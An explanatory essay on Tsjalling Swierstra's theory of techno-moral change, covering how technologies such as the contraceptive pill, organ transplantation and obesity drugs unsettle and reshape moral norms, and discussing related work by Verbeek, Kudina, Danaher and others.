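# Tsjalling Swierstra's theory of techno-moral change

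## What Swierstra means by techno-moral change

Techno-moral change is change in moral norms, values or practices that a technology helps to cause. The usual example is the contraceptive pill, which helped to overturn the sexual morality its first critics had used to condemn it. The Dutch philosopher Tsjalling Swierstra coined the term while teaching at the University of Twente, and he has been a full professor at Maastricht University since 2010. According to Maastricht University's *Prof Dr T.E. Swierstra*, his work deals with public controversies over cloning, genomics, nanotechnology and other new fields, and in all of them he asks how technology and morality shape each other.

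### Two views that Swierstra rejects

Swierstra sets his idea against two older views of whether people or technology is in charge. On one of them, people decide what they value and technology supplies the means. A machine can fail or do damage, but it doesn't change the standards by which people judge it. In their programmatic paper *Ethics in Technological Culture*, Keulartz, Schermer, Swierstra and colleagues (2004) found this view throughout applied ethics. They noted that the index of Beauchamp and Childress's famous handbook of medical ethics had no entry for "technology". An index proves little by itself, but the omission fits their wider complaint that ethicists attended only to people and their actions.

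Kant made a serious argument that morality cannot change. If it could, we could rightly condemn a person today for doing what was a duty yesterday. Swierstra (2013) reports this argument in *Nanotechnology and Technomoral Change* and replies mainly with history. He uses "morality" to mean the norms and values that people live by, and those have plainly changed. A Kantian could accept this and still hold that what is right has stayed the same, so the disagreement is partly about what "morality" means.

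The opposite view is that technology follows its own course and people have to adapt. Swierstra quotes the motto of the 1933 Chicago World's Fair, "Science Finds – Industry Applies – Man Conforms". He and his co-authors find a gloomy version of this view in Martin Heidegger and Jacques Ellul. A cheerful version is popular with promoters of new technology, who point out that vaccination, trains and in vitro fertilisation all shocked people at first and no longer do. Swierstra accepts that people get used to things, but he denies that technology has a course of its own. Sociologists and historians who studied how technologies develop found several workable designs at most stages, and the ones without enough social support were abandoned. Many products are now designed for safety, health and sustainability because of long political struggles.

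Swierstra's alternative is co-evolution, a process in which technology and morality keep shaping each other, with neither in full control. He compares it to a marriage without the possibility of divorce. He writes almost entirely about technology's effect on morality because he thinks morality's effect on technology is already well documented. As a result, a hasty reader of the 2013 article could think he believes technology is in control.

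He also notices that both sides in most technology debates judge an invention by today's morality. Promoters argue that it will serve existing values (less disease, less hunger), and opponents argue that it will damage them. Hardly anyone considers that morality itself might change.

### Routine and reflection

To explain how a device could affect morality, Swierstra draws on the American pragmatist philosopher John Dewey, who started from people acting in the world and held that they reflect when their habits run into trouble. Swierstra applies this to morals. For him, a value is something people find important, such as trust, and a norm is a rule for acting on it, such as keeping promises. Norms and values are moral when they concern what people owe one another or what makes a life good.

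Most of the time nobody thinks about moral routines. Swierstra, Stemerding and Boenink (2009), in *Exploring Techno-Moral Change*, suppose that these routines began as deliberate answers to practical problems, such as a clash of interests, and later became habits. They take an example from the British philosopher Bernard Williams, in which someone considers killing an obnoxious colleague and, after careful thought, decides against it because killing is immoral. His answer is right, but something is still badly wrong with him, because the question would not occur to a decent person. Swierstra concludes that, in general, norms are more effective the less visible they are.

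A milder example comes from his own teaching. In *Identifying the Normative Challenges Posed by Technology's 'Soft' Impacts*, Swierstra (2015) describes asking students to write down the norms they are following in his class. They manage only a few, all ones that they and their classmates keep breaking: come on time, listen respectfully, turn off your phone. Presumably nobody lists the norm against hitting the lecturer. This is an anecdote, not an experiment, but it shows why asking people to list their values would be a poor way to find out what their morality contains.

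Reflection starts when a routine stops working. People may disobey a norm openly, or two norms may conflict, as when a friend confides that he is unfaithful and his wife then asks you where he was. Or people may face a new problem that the routine can't satisfactorily solve. Swierstra reserves the word "ethics" for the conscious reflection and argument that follow, and uses "morality" for the norms and values themselves. He describes morality as "cold" and ethics as "hot", in the sense that heat makes a norm fluid, so that people can reshape it. In 2009 he and his co-authors counted health, safety and economic growth among the values that were usually cold in debates about technology, and the medical use of embryonic stem cells among the hot topics. A value can matter a great deal and still be cold, because "cold" means only that people have stopped arguing about it for the time being.

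### From one routine to the next

New technology is one of the things that can unsettle a moral norm. The cycle begins with a routine that suits people's circumstances. Then a new device or technique changes what they can do or notice, which philosophers call technological mediation, and the old norm no longer fits so well. People stop taking it for granted and begin to argue about it, some doubting it and others defending it. Swierstra calls this destabilisation. Restabilisation follows if the parties restore some fit between the technology and the morality around it, and people eventually follow the new or repaired norm with as little thought as they gave the old one.

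Swierstra, Stemerding and Boenink distinguish three ways of restoring the fit. The technology can give way, as in their example of human reproductive cloning, where the principle of doing no harm blocked experiments. The morality can give way instead, or both can change to some extent. Destabilisation does not always lead to moral change. In his 2015 article, Swierstra allows that people may reaffirm the old norm, perhaps with a better understanding of it, reach a new consensus, or never settle the matter.

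The 2009 chapter stresses that a technology "never determines" whether morals will change or in which direction. It can make one position easier to argue for and another harder, but only within the values already available to people. The pill strengthened women's claim to sexual autonomy in societies that already placed some value on autonomy, but in a patriarchal society it could deepen their subjection. In 2015 Swierstra goes further, writing that technology can provoke moral change but does not cause it. This contrast seems to me too strong, since whatever provokes a change is ordinarily among its causes. His examples support the weaker claim that no technology is enough by itself to produce a particular morality.

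### Which consequences count as moral

Swierstra and his co-authors distinguish the moral consequences of a new technology from its morally relevant ones. If a new drug damages the liver, that is morally relevant, and people can judge it by a standard they already held, that injuring patients is wrong. When a technology changes the standard itself, that is a moral consequence. A hypothetical example in the 2009 chapter is an obesity pill that leads people to see an illness where they used to see a weak character. In the chapter, they also distinguish describing or predicting such a change from approving of it.

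Swierstra's distinction between hard and soft impacts partly overlaps with his idea of techno-moral change. An impact is hard if people can quantify it, agree that it is a harm, and can trace it directly to the technology, as with explosions and poisonings. An impact is soft if it fails to meet at least one of these conditions. One example is the worry that the internet makes its users shallow and less able to concentrate. Such an effect is difficult to quantify, people disagree about whether the new habits of mind are worse or merely different, and much depends on what each user does online.

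The line between hard and soft impacts is gradual, and it shifts over time. Researchers might be able to calculate the chance that a genetically modified organism will spread in the wild, for example, while nobody can agree on whether that would be a problem. Swierstra observes that being "unnatural" once counted as a clear harm but now hardly concerns engineers, while sustainability has become a hard criterion. He reports this distinction more than he endorses it. In his view, policymakers and technology companies use it to decide which effects they will answer for, which leaves nobody accountable for soft impacts.

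The two distinctions do not quite match, because a change in moral standards is a soft impact, but a soft impact need not change any moral standard. If a device left its users lonelier, it might be impossible to show that the device was responsible, but people would still judge the loneliness bad by standards they already held.

### Organ transplantation in the Netherlands

Organ transplantation has gone through the cycle more than once. Surgeons in the United States carried out the first successful kidney transplant in 1954, between living identical twins. The donor could live with one kidney, and a body does not reject tissue from an identical twin. But a heart donor cannot survive the donation, and nearly all patients who need a transplant have no identical twin.

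The first obstacle was the definition of death. Doctors counted people as dead when their heartbeat and breathing had stopped for good. Taking vital organs from the living was clearly immoral, but organs deteriorate fast once blood stops flowing, so the donor had to be, as Swierstra puts it, "dead enough, but not yet completely dead". The donor's rights now conflicted with those of the patient who needed the organ. In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed counting a person as dead once their brain had irreversibly stopped working, even if a ventilator kept the lungs moving and the heart was still beating. Surgeons could then take organs from bodies that were alive under the old definition.

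Swierstra calls brain death a moral innovation. It was an unusual one because it kept the norm against taking vital organs from the living but changed who counted as living, and therefore whom the norm protected. His account also leaves out a second technology, the ventilator, which was sustaining patients who would never wake. The Harvard committee cited the burden of caring for these patients, along with the demand for organs, as a reason for the new definition. Denmark and Japan had the same machines but accepted brain death only in the 1990s, which is good evidence for Swierstra's claim that technology does not determine the outcome.

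The second obstacle, rejection, had a technical remedy. Cyclosporin, a drug that suppresses immune reactions, turned transplantation from a marginal experiment into a mainstream treatment. More and more patients claimed it as their right, and donor organs ran short. In Swierstra's account, this technical success created a new moral problem. But while the drug may well have intensified the debate about scarcity, it cannot have started it. Cyclosporin came into general use only in the 1980s, whereas the Dutch Red Cross had proposed as early as 1969 that everyone who had not objected should count as a donor, and the Health Council, which advises the Dutch government, made a similar proposal in 1975.

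Growing demand also doesn't explain the whole shortage. The Health Council of the Netherlands, in *New options for organ donation* (2003), put the number of kidney transplants from dead donors at around 370 a year, with no substantial increase in two decades. It blamed frequent refusals by families and a fall in fatal traffic accidents, the latter of which has nothing to do with moral views about donation.

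In *Forging a fit between technology and morality*, Swierstra, van de Bovenkamp and Trappenburg (2010) trace the history of the Dutch debate on organ donation. In their account, the principles of bodily integrity and self-determination were so robust that they contributed to the scarcity of organs and kept surgeons from making full use of transplantation, a situation they call a "moral stand-still". The Organ Donation Act of 1998 fits this description because it set up a register in which people could consent, refuse, or leave the decision to someone else, and did not treat silence as consent. Swierstra and his co-authors argue that, because the main principles did not change, people experimented with technical solutions and reinterpreted the parts of morality that seemed easier to change.

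In 2013 Swierstra listed several competing remedies for the organ shortage. Some were technical, such as artificial organs or organs from animals. Others would change the rules or the attitudes behind them. The state could presume consent, or campaign for donation instead of informing people neutrally. Doctors could reserve organs for those willing to donate their own. New rules could make it easier for relatives to donate to one another, at the risk of pressure within the family. The boldest remedy was to accept buying kidneys from poor people abroad as moral. Swierstra declined to predict which remedies would be adopted, and asked only that the public consider the technical and moral ones together.

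Both kinds have since made progress. In 2020 the Netherlands introduced a register that records adults who do not respond as having no objection to donation, which changed what silence means. Anyone can still refuse, so a form of self-determination has survived. On the technical side, *The Moral Life of Organs in an Age of Technological Innovation* (2026), on the Blog of the APA, describes as routine two techniques that let surgeons use organs they might once have discarded. One uses a machine to keep an organ supplied outside the body. The other, normothermic regional perfusion, restores the flow of warm blood to organs inside the donor's body after death. The essay complains that this is happening with little public discussion.

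By 2015, determining death had become a matter of settled procedure. The Health Council of the Netherlands' *Determining death in postmortal organ donation* (2015) set out a national guideline for three situations in which donation can follow death, with an updated protocol for brain death. Regional perfusion calls one part of that settlement into question. Doctors declare a donor dead because circulation has stopped permanently, but then restart part of it, and critics ask whether the declaration still holds.

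## How a technology strengthens or weakens a norm

Swierstra explains how a device first unsettles a norm by drawing on the theory of technological mediation, mainly the version Peter-Paul Verbeek developed at the University of Twente.

### Perception and action

*Materializing Morality* (Verbeek 2006) begins with Heidegger's observation that someone driving a nail pays attention to the nail and notices the hammer only when it breaks. People don't notice a tool while it works, but it still affects how they deal with the world.

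Part of this effect is on perception. Verbeek takes from the American philosopher Don Ihde the idea that an instrument amplifies some aspects of reality and reduces others. An infrared camera hides most of a tree's visible features but shows whether the tree is healthy. Verbeek explains the effect on action using the work of Bruno Latour and Madeleine Akrich, who compared artefacts to film scripts because artefacts encourage some actions and discourage others. A speed bump slows drivers down because it can damage their shock absorbers, whereas a road sign works only through its meaning. A technology's effect also depends largely on how people use it. Inventors developed the telephone as an aid for the hard of hearing, and it changed social life only because people used it for something else.

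Verbeek wrote to persuade engineers that they answer moral questions whenever they design something, even unintentionally. He was mainly concerned with how people behave. A speed bump can make a street safer without changing anyone's opinion of speeding, so his vocabulary leaves open how a device could change the norm itself. Swierstra tries to explain this in his 2013 paper.

### What people can see

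Many norms rest on beliefs about consequences, so a technology can weaken a norm by changing those beliefs. When Swierstra was young, a polite host offered guests a cigarette, which would shock guests today. He attributes this change to X-rays and the computers that uncovered the statistical link between smoking and cancer. This overstates their role, since the studies that established the link around 1950 relied largely on asking hospital patients how much they smoked. But the example does show that a norm can reverse while the value behind it stays the same. Hosts still want to treat their guests well, but they have learned that offering cigarettes is a bad way to do it.

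Technology can hide consequences too. People who chopped their own firewood saw what they were doing to the woods nearby. Few people with central heating connect a warm room with the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico.

Perception also affects whom people take into account. Television showed viewers distant hunger, and in Swierstra's view this gave them a new obligation, though a more pressing duty could override it. Verbeek's own example is obstetric ultrasound. Doctors can use a scan to measure the thickness of the foetus's neck, which indicates the risk of Down's syndrome, so parents come to see the foetus in terms of health and disease. Some would rather not know, but as *Accounting for the Moral Significance of Technology* points out, they are aware that the scan can reveal a genetic condition, which makes the question hard to avoid.

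Remote weapons can have the opposite effect. Swierstra cites the philosopher Günther Anders, who argued that weapons of mass destruction cut the tie between killer and victim. A Pentagon employee can press a button and go home to dinner. Drones may not have this effect, despite the physical distance, because their operators watch a target for a long time before an attack and may form an unwanted bond with the person they are about to kill.

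The last of these mechanisms concerns humanity's place in the world. Galileo's telescope helped to show that the earth is not the centre of the universe, and weakened belief in an ordered creation with humans at the top. Brain research may similarly weaken ideas of guilt if it leads people to regard offenders as ill rather than evil. Swierstra thinks such discoveries can unsettle conceptions of the good life. This is the loosest part of his account, because any effect of astronomy on people's ideas of how to live is indirect, and he does not explain how it comes about.

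### What people can do

Nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Philosophers express this as "ought implies can", a principle they usually credit to Kant, though Swierstra cites Hume. Swierstra adds a partial converse, "Can sometimes implies ought". A woman who cannot swim has no duty to jump in after a drowning man, but she may have one once she learns to swim.

Being able to do something only sometimes creates a duty to do it, because there must already be a reason to do it. The woman already had a reason to want the man saved, and the swimming lessons only removed her excuse. The mechanism therefore works best where people already share the relevant value, and it explains new duties better than new values.

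Swierstra's fullest example is preimplantation diagnosis, in which doctors test embryos in the laboratory and can choose not to implant those with a particular condition. Before such tests existed, the parents of a severely disabled child could only accept what God or fate had sent them. Their moral task was to find a place in their lives for what had happened, and some later felt that the experience had enriched them. Once there is a test, declining it is also a choice, and other people may ask the parents to justify it. Swierstra says it goes much too far to claim that parents who decline the test freely choose to have a disabled child. But he reports signs of growing pressure on women in known risk groups to use the tests, and thinks openness to whatever comes has become harder to defend as part of a good life.

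The example of the drowning man only partly fits embryo selection. A swimmer rescues someone who already exists, whereas selecting an embryo cures nobody and determines which child will be born. People disagree about whether parents owe this to anyone, and the existence of a test cannot settle that disagreement. But because of the test, parents who would never have faced the question now have to answer it.

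When a technology gives people new powers, it also changes whom they hold responsible. In the Netherlands, the parents of a severely disabled girl named Kelly sued the hospital for not testing the foetus despite the family's history of hereditary disease. But technology can also give people an excuse. Swierstra and Waelbers (2010) observe in *Designing a Good Life* that shoppers can hardly buy food responsibly when they do not know where it comes from or how producers process it. When an email fails to arrive, people tend to blame the software.

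In a footnote to the 2013 paper, Swierstra warns against separating perception and action too sharply. People who discover that they can change a miserable condition may begin to see it as an injustice rather than bad luck.

### Breaking a norm unpunished

Norms depend partly on punishment, and some devices let people escape it. Swierstra's example is an artificial hymen, a capsule of fake blood that a bride can use to convince her husband she is a virgin. It protects her from the penalties for premarital sex, which include shaming, a cancelled wedding, and much worse. When the capsule reached the Middle East, the religious authority Abdel Moati Bayoumi objected that it encouraged illicit sex.

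Swierstra notes that the capsule lets a woman evade the virginity norm and confirm it at the same time, and he leaves open which effect is greater. There is some reason to expect it to confirm the norm, at least at first, because it works only in secret. Every deceived husband sees more evidence that brides are virgins, and nobody has to defend the norm in public. The contraceptive pill also removed a penalty, unwanted pregnancy, but it stayed useful when women no longer hid their sex lives. If the capsule became common knowledge, however, blood would no longer be evidence of virginity, and families would have to stop testing or find another test.

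### Morality as a force field

The description so far, in which each mechanism acts on a single norm, is what Swierstra calls a gross oversimplification. He pictures morality as a force field in which norms and values compete. He thinks people largely agree about which values matter but differ over how much weight each has when values conflict. A father may care about both his daughter's happiness and his family's standing, and only find out which matters more to him when he has to choose. A technology can change the relative force of a norm or value, or the number of people to whom it appeals.

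Swierstra's main example is the contraceptive pill. Before it arrived, the dominant morality in the Netherlands allowed sex only within marriage and to have children, and it restricted women's sexuality more than men's. Abortion was a crime, and the law did not recognise rape within marriage. In the following decades, sex before marriage became acceptable, couples began to plan their children, women's sexual autonomy became a firm principle, and marital rape became a crime. Swierstra calls the pill a motor of this change, though how much of it the pill caused is disputed.

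Dutch doctors' attitudes to contraception show how one norm can affect another. Before the pill, most general practitioners discouraged contraceptives because the available methods were unreliable. If one failed, the woman might seek an illegal and dangerous abortion, and the doctor who had recommended the method feared sharing the responsibility. The pill was the first truly reliable contraceptive, so doctors who wanted to prevent abortions now had good reason to promote it.

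The doctors' opposition to abortion, which had supported the case against contraception, now supported the case for it. Their feelings about abortion did not have to become any stronger or weaker for this to happen. This fits the picture of a force field, but it also suggests that Swierstra's two variables, a value's strength and its following, are too few, because a technology can change which side a value supports while both stay the same.

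Swierstra notes that more than forty years after the pill arrived, many Dutch people were still deliberately living by the morals of the 1950s, while others had believed in sexual freedom or female autonomy long before it. The wish for sex without pregnancy is also much older than the pill, and he mentions medieval condoms made of pig's bladder. The balance between these views shifted as more people felt able to take the dominant norms less seriously and once-marginal views gained acceptance. Where the pill deepened women's subjection, this was partly because a wife could no longer use the risk of pregnancy as a reason to refuse sex.

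The metaphor is hard to apply because nobody can observe moral force directly. Swierstra infers it from the choices people make when values conflict. But a device that removes the penalty for breaking a norm can change those choices without changing people's convictions. To tell whether the norm has weakened or people just no longer face the penalty, a researcher would also need to know what they teach their children and what they still condemn in others.

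### Sorting the mechanisms

Swierstra and the philosopher Katinka Waelbers had already arranged many of these effects in a matrix for engineers, published online in 2010 and in print in 2012. Its columns are three kinds of reasons people act on: what they believe is the case, what they can do, and what they ought to do. Its rows are three subjects of moral concern: the people affected (stakeholders), the consequences, and the good life. Swierstra and Waelbers tried it out on the Google PowerMeter, a free online service that showed households how much electricity they used.

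| | Is | Can | Ought |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stakeholders** | *Presence:* friends and relatives can see a user's consumption and take an interest in it | *Empowerment:* they can comment on the user's way of life | *Rights:* a norm may arise against using more than one's friends do, along with new claims to privacy |
| **Consequences** | *Anticipatory knowledge:* users see the cost, but perhaps not the environmental damage | *Practical affordances:* they can cut their bills, or use an appliance more because it proves cheap to run | *Responsibilities:* they become answerable for their consumption, mainly in financial terms |
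| **Good life** | *Contingency:* the bill is no longer something that simply happens to them once a year | *Freedom:* they have more information, but also more social pressure | *Flourishing:* thrifty users may relax, seeing no need to be "more Catholic than the Pope" |

The exercise revealed effects a designer could easily miss. For instance, the meter might increase consumption. Swierstra and Waelbers pointed to the energy-saving bulbs of the 1990s, which were so cheap to run that people began lighting gardens and corridors they had left dark. The two also suggested that the programmers could display expected savings in carbon dioxide as well as in dollars. Google closed the service in 2011, so their forecasts were barely tested.

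The boxes in the matrix overlap. The authors acknowledge that the first two rows mirror each other, because a stakeholder by definition bears the consequences. The columns are not independent either, since new duties usually follow from new knowledge and new powers. The matrix is therefore more useful as a list of questions than as a theory of how norms change.

In 2023 John Danaher and Henrik Skaug Sætra proposed a broader classification, with six mechanisms in three domains. In the decisional domain, a technology changes people's options or makes those options easier or harder to choose. In the relational domain, it makes new relationships possible, changes the burdens and expectations within existing ones, or shifts the balance of power. In the perceptual domain, the single mechanism is that a technology gives people new information, mental models or metaphors.

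The relational domain is the most useful addition. Constant access to email, for example, has led many employers and colleagues to expect a prompt reply, and some countries have responded with laws against messages outside working hours. Swierstra's remarks on responsibility touch on such cases, but he does not treat relationships as a separate category. The idea that a technology can raise the costs of breaking a norm also broadens his point about sanctions. For instance, a girl in a strict religious community who could once ignore a rule among friends now risks someone filming her with a phone.

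Danaher and Sætra also trace how a change in one norm leads to changes in others. Contraception made sex outside marriage more acceptable. Some people who then had sex outside marriage had children anyway, because they used no contraception or it failed. As these births became more common, the stigma attached to them declined. Danaher and Sætra do not rank the mechanisms they list or explain when a change in options or costs will alter a norm rather than only behaviour.

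### Starting from the device or from the debate

Swierstra borrows from mediation theory, which starts from the relation between people and a particular artefact, such as parents looking at an ultrasound screen. He starts instead from the norms a group shares and the public controversy that breaks out when those norms come under pressure. A mediation theorist would still find plenty to study in a scan that everybody agreed about, but Swierstra would find much less.

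Verbeek also differs from Swierstra and Waelbers over how sharply to distinguish people from things. In *Technology design as experimental ethics*, Verbeek (2013) endorses the view that philosophers need to blur the boundary. Swierstra and Waelbers keep it clearer, arguing that artefacts affect people's reasons for acting rather than pushing them about as one billiard ball pushes another. People can step back and evaluate those reasons, which leaves more room for the arguments that interest Swierstra.

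In *Moral Hermeneutics and Technology* (2023), Olya Kudina, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, tries to study changes in values from within the relations between people and artefacts. She thinks that mediation theorists have explained how technologies shape moral decisions but have neglected how the values guiding those decisions change. By "moral hermeneutics" she means the process by which people make moral sense of a situation, including the technology in it. She objects that Swierstra's emphasis on disruption is too narrow, because a device can give a value new meaning without any crisis. Swierstra allows that technology can stabilise and affirm norms but finds the destabilising cases more interesting, so he and Kudina disagree mostly about which cases to study.

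One of her cases is the contact-tracing apps that governments introduced in 2020 to warn people who might have been near someone with COVID-19. Some countries made the apps compulsory, while others stressed that they were voluntary. Most of the apps relied on a notification system from Google and Apple whose workings remained secret. People soon began to discuss the apps as a conflict between privacy and solidarity. Even where people were free to refuse, governments appealed to their responsibility for others, which some felt as indirect coercion. Some users compromised by turning the app on when they went out and off when they arrived at a gathering, to avoid repeated alerts and save the battery.

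Kudina concludes that people had to work out what values such as privacy and responsibility meant in an unfamiliar situation. The case supports that conclusion, but it is weaker evidence that the values themselves changed. Someone who turns off an app to save the battery may think about privacy as before. Her study of YouTube comments on Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a built-in camera, comes closer to showing such a change. Companies and lawmakers mostly defined privacy as control over information, while she found that the commenters understood it in several ways. Showing that the meaning of privacy had changed, and not only that it varied, would require a comparison over time.

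In *A Modest Art*, Kamphof applies Swierstra's account of broken routines on this smaller scale, to privacy in technologically monitored homecare. She stresses that people do not simply adjust their values to whatever a device makes possible, because those values are tied to their identity and shared culture. In a reply, *Towards a Phenomenology of Technologically Mediated Moral Change*, Sharon (2015) welcomes the attention to practice and relationships after some rather "heroic" theories, but regards Kamphof's approach as a supplement to them. On this view, a carer's adjustment is a small instance of techno-moral change. It would change the shared morality that Swierstra studies only if other people adopted it and began to expect it of one another.

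## The obesity pill scenario, step by step

If technology can change moral standards, the standards people use to judge a new device today may have shifted by the time it is in general use. In *Exploring Techno-Moral Change*, Swierstra, Stemerding and Boenink proposed a way to imagine such shifts beforehand. They tried it on an invented drug, the ObesityPill, which would let people eat all they wanted without gaining weight. The pill would come out of genomics, the study of an organism's whole set of genes, but they did not specify how it would work.

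The method produces a techno-moral scenario, a story about a possible future in which both a technology and the morality around it have changed. It is not a forecast, since the authors thought nobody can predict the effects of a technology, partly because people react to predictions. European distrust of Monsanto's genetically modified crops had taken policymakers by surprise, and they thought a scenario might prepare policymakers for the next controversy. It would also let citizens discuss a technology together with the society it might help to bring about. The authors called this "controlled speculation", a phrase of the Dutch technology researcher Arie Rip. The speculation is controlled because it starts from things people already believe and arguments they already use.

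### The starting positions and the stock of arguments

The scenario describes two positions on obesity that were competing for dominance in the Netherlands in 2009. According to the first, obesity shows a weak will, everyone has a duty to keep a healthy weight, and other people have no obligation to help or to pay for the illnesses that follow. According to the second, which was popular among policymakers and scientists, surroundings that make unhealthy living easy are to blame, and the state should change them. Moralists objected that some people behave badly in any surroundings. Policymakers replied that circumstances largely determine how people live, so it makes little sense to lecture them about free choice.

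To work out how these camps would react to a pill, the authors used NEST-ethics, Swierstra and Rip's catalogue of arguments that recur in debates about new and emerging science and technology (NEST). Such debates typically open with a promise that the technology will have good consequences, giving people more control over the world and making them better off. Sceptics can doubt that the promise is realistic, warn that side effects will outweigh the benefits, propose a better way to reach the same end, or deny that the end is good. Some deaf people, for instance, deny that a device to restore hearing would improve their lives.

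Opponents also appeal to rights, usually on behalf of individuals who might suffer for the general good. Promoters usually accept the principle but argue that it doesn't apply to this technology, that it supports the opposite conclusion, or that another principle matters more. Questions of justice tend to come up once people have broadly accepted the technology and want to know who will get it. Promoters expect the benefits to trickle down to the poor, while critics think this will require political intervention.

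Arguments about the good life mostly concern how much control over fate people should want. Promoters admire humanity for pushing past its limits. Critics answer that people shouldn't play God, that a life in which nothing resists our wishes would lose its meaning, or that social problems need social solutions. The catalogue also covers arguments about progress in general, such as whether anyone can steer it. Promoters often say that the new device resembles something society has already accepted, or that people will soon get used to it, while critics warn of a slippery slope.

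The authors gave each argument a code number so that a scenario writer could work through the list and imagine how each one would sound in the case at hand. Different writers would produce different stories from the same list. The authors considered this an advantage because they wanted to stimulate the moral imagination, not establish the truth. However, the list cannot show which of two stories is more likely.

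### The quarrel over the pill

A scenario has four stages: status quo, novelty, conflict and closure. Here the status quo is the rivalry between moralists and policymakers. The novelty is the pill and its promoters' promises. The promoters say that the pill will cure obesity and spare society the cost, and that nobody has grounds to deny it to others. They say it will be expensive at first, but the price will fall as sales grow, and the obesity gap between rich and poor will close. They also promise that it will give people control over their bodies. These promises all appeal to values people already hold, which makes the pill look like a neutral tool.

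The moralists are outraged that people can now buy a healthy body instead of earning it. They believe in free choice, so they find it hard to deny anyone the right to buy the pill. Instead they reinterpret autonomy, arguing that people who take the pill only exchange dependence on their bodies for dependence on medical technology. They predict that people who leave self-control to a drug will grow morally weaker, and that a slim figure will no longer be something to be proud of. They have little to say about fair distribution, because they despise the pill anyway.

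Policymakers have different objections. Obesity affects poor people most, and they may be unable to afford the pill. Once the rich can protect themselves, governments may lose interest in changing the surroundings that make everyone else fat. Someone who stays thin only through permanent medication is arguably still ill, so the pill would spread medicine further into daily life without making people healthy. For these policymakers, autonomy means first of all that people are entitled to surroundings that allow them real choices. Some hardliners would ban the pill until everyone has them.

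The promoters reply to the moralists that autonomy means letting consumers decide, and that Greek, Roman and Christian thinkers recommended self-control only because they lacked an effective drug. They reply to the policymakers that results are what count. They argue that wealthy customers can volunteer to test the pill, and that if it works for them, justice requires making it available to all. The state could then stop interfering in how people eat.

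Everyone in this debate wants people to have a healthy weight, but each camp ties that goal to a particular means. Moralists want people to reach it through willpower, and policymakers through healthy surroundings. The pill separates the goal from both means by offering the same weight through medicine. Each camp then has to decide whether it cared about weight as such, or about character or social justice, which helps explain why people who agree that the pill works can still disagree about it. Swierstra and colleagues consider this separation of a goal from its accepted means a major element of moral change that people often overlook.

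The authors observe that both camps feel threatened by the pill, though for different reasons. Because the authors wrote both camps' lines, this reflects their own assumptions and is not evidence of how people would react.

### How the story ends

Imagining how the quarrel ends is the most speculative step, and the authors offer two guides for judging which endings are plausible. The first is that some parts of morality change more slowly than others. Abstract principles such as autonomy change slowly because they have proved useful in many settings. Interpretations of these principles for a particular practice, such as the idea that respecting a patient's autonomy requires informed consent, change faster. Concrete rulings, such as whether doctors should ask a ten-year-old for consent, change fastest. The authors compare this to the view from a speeding train, where the foreground rushes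 past and the horizon hardly moves. An ending that fits the slow-moving principles is more plausible than one that violates them.

A footnote lists exceptions to the rule that old and widespread beliefs tend to last. The beliefs that homosexuality is perverse and that men naturally rank above women were very old, yet they lost much of their force within a few decades, partly because of the contraceptive pill. These exceptions seriously weaken the rule because they include some of the largest moral changes of the twentieth century, which a forecaster relying on it in 1950 would have missed.

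The other guide is that norms gain influence when people can follow them without too much hardship, as in Swierstra's principle that "can" sometimes implies "ought". A pill makes a healthy weight easier to reach, so it strengthens the case for taking medication and weakens the case for self-denial.

The authors use these guides to sketch one ending, which they call "the liberation of fun". Doctors first prescribe the pill only to pathologically obese patients for whom nothing else has worked. Withholding it would harm them, so hardly anyone objects. But no sharp medical line separates these patients from people with bad habits, especially if genes partly determine willpower. Because others look down on them, obese people have good reason to want a diagnosis, and some press their doctors for a prescription. Others buy the pill on the internet, and it becomes a lifestyle drug.

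People then come to see obesity as a disease rather than a sin. Users regard exercise as a waste of time and celebrate that illness is no longer the punishment for pleasure. They pay for the pill themselves, so they see no reason to feel guilty. People also begin to question why the state should hold food companies responsible or discourage the use of lifts. Some moralists still praise "natural" weight, but other people regard their self-control as a quaint form of masochism.

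In this ending people keep the principles of autonomy, justice and doing no harm, but reinterpret them until they support the pill. That makes the story believable but also exposes a weakness of the first guide. If the same principles can support either banning the pill or selling it to everyone, knowing that they will last rules out very few outcomes. The authors say that a full study would include several endings, including one in which society changes the technology instead of its morals.

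### Three versions of 2020

Two years later, Swierstra and Keulartz published three such endings in *Obesity in 2020*. They wrote each one from the standpoint of the view that had become dominant in it by 2020, and tried not to take sides.

In "Health as merit", genomics produces no cure but allows doctors to match diet and exercise to each patient's genes. Weight becomes an individual responsibility. Since people can now prevent obesity, they must do so if they want others to share their medical costs. Patients who say nothing works must complete a strict regime before they can apply for help. A group of mostly young *bons vivants* refuses to live this way and offers to give up any claim to support.

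In the "Corporate responsibility" scenario there is no cure either, but privatised railways and energy companies have disappointed the public, and people expect more of the state. Obese customers sue fast-food chains, schools and employers. They lose most of the cases but persuade the public that many parties share the blame. Chocolate bars carry health warnings with a photograph of an unhappy obese person, and the state screens everyone's genes from childhood. Protesters lay out public banquets and invite people of every genetic type to eat the same food.

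The third story is a longer version of "the liberation of fun". The government subsidises a drug for a small group of patients whom the industry had ignored, and its use then spreads. Obesity becomes a sign of low income. The narrator remarks that the poor can still eat less and exercise more, since both are free.

According to Swierstra and Keulartz, the stories differ in whether genomics leads only to prevention or also to a pill. Only the third story has the pill. The first two share the same technology but differ in their politics, so they are better illustrations than the third of Swierstra's claim that technology does not determine morality. Morality is also part of the reason they have no pill. In "Health as merit" investors turn to more "honourable" medicines, and in "Corporate responsibility" they move their money into healthier food.

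Each story assigns responsibility to a different party. In 2018 the Italian sociologist Simone Arnaldi argued that techno-moral scenarios should address responsibility more explicitly, because the word has several meanings and institutions differ in how they assign it. Arnaldi proposed a revised procedure for public workshops, tried out on human enhancement, in which participants also compare these ways of assigning responsibility. The revision develops part of the existing method, since Swierstra and Keulartz had already included the redistribution of responsibility in their list of questions.

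Others have used scenarios inside companies. *Moral Imagination for Engineering Teams* (2024), by Geoff Keeling, Benjamin Lange and colleagues, describes exercises in which product and engineering teams played roles in fictional stories about emerging technologies, justified their decisions and considered whom these would affect. The 2009 scenario was meant to inform public debate, whereas these exercises are meant for the people who build the product.

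### The drugs that arrived

The effective drugs came from research on hormones, not from genomics. GLP-1 drugs imitate a hormone that helps to control blood sugar and appetite. The United States approved one of them, semaglutide, for type 2 diabetes in 2017 under the name Ozempic. In 2021 it approved a higher dose, Wegovy, for people with obesity and for overweight people with a related medical problem. *The Ethics of Ozempic and Wegovy* (Ryan and Savulescu, 2025) cites a two-year trial in which participants taking semaglutide lost 15.2% of their body weight on average, compared with 2.6% for those on a placebo.

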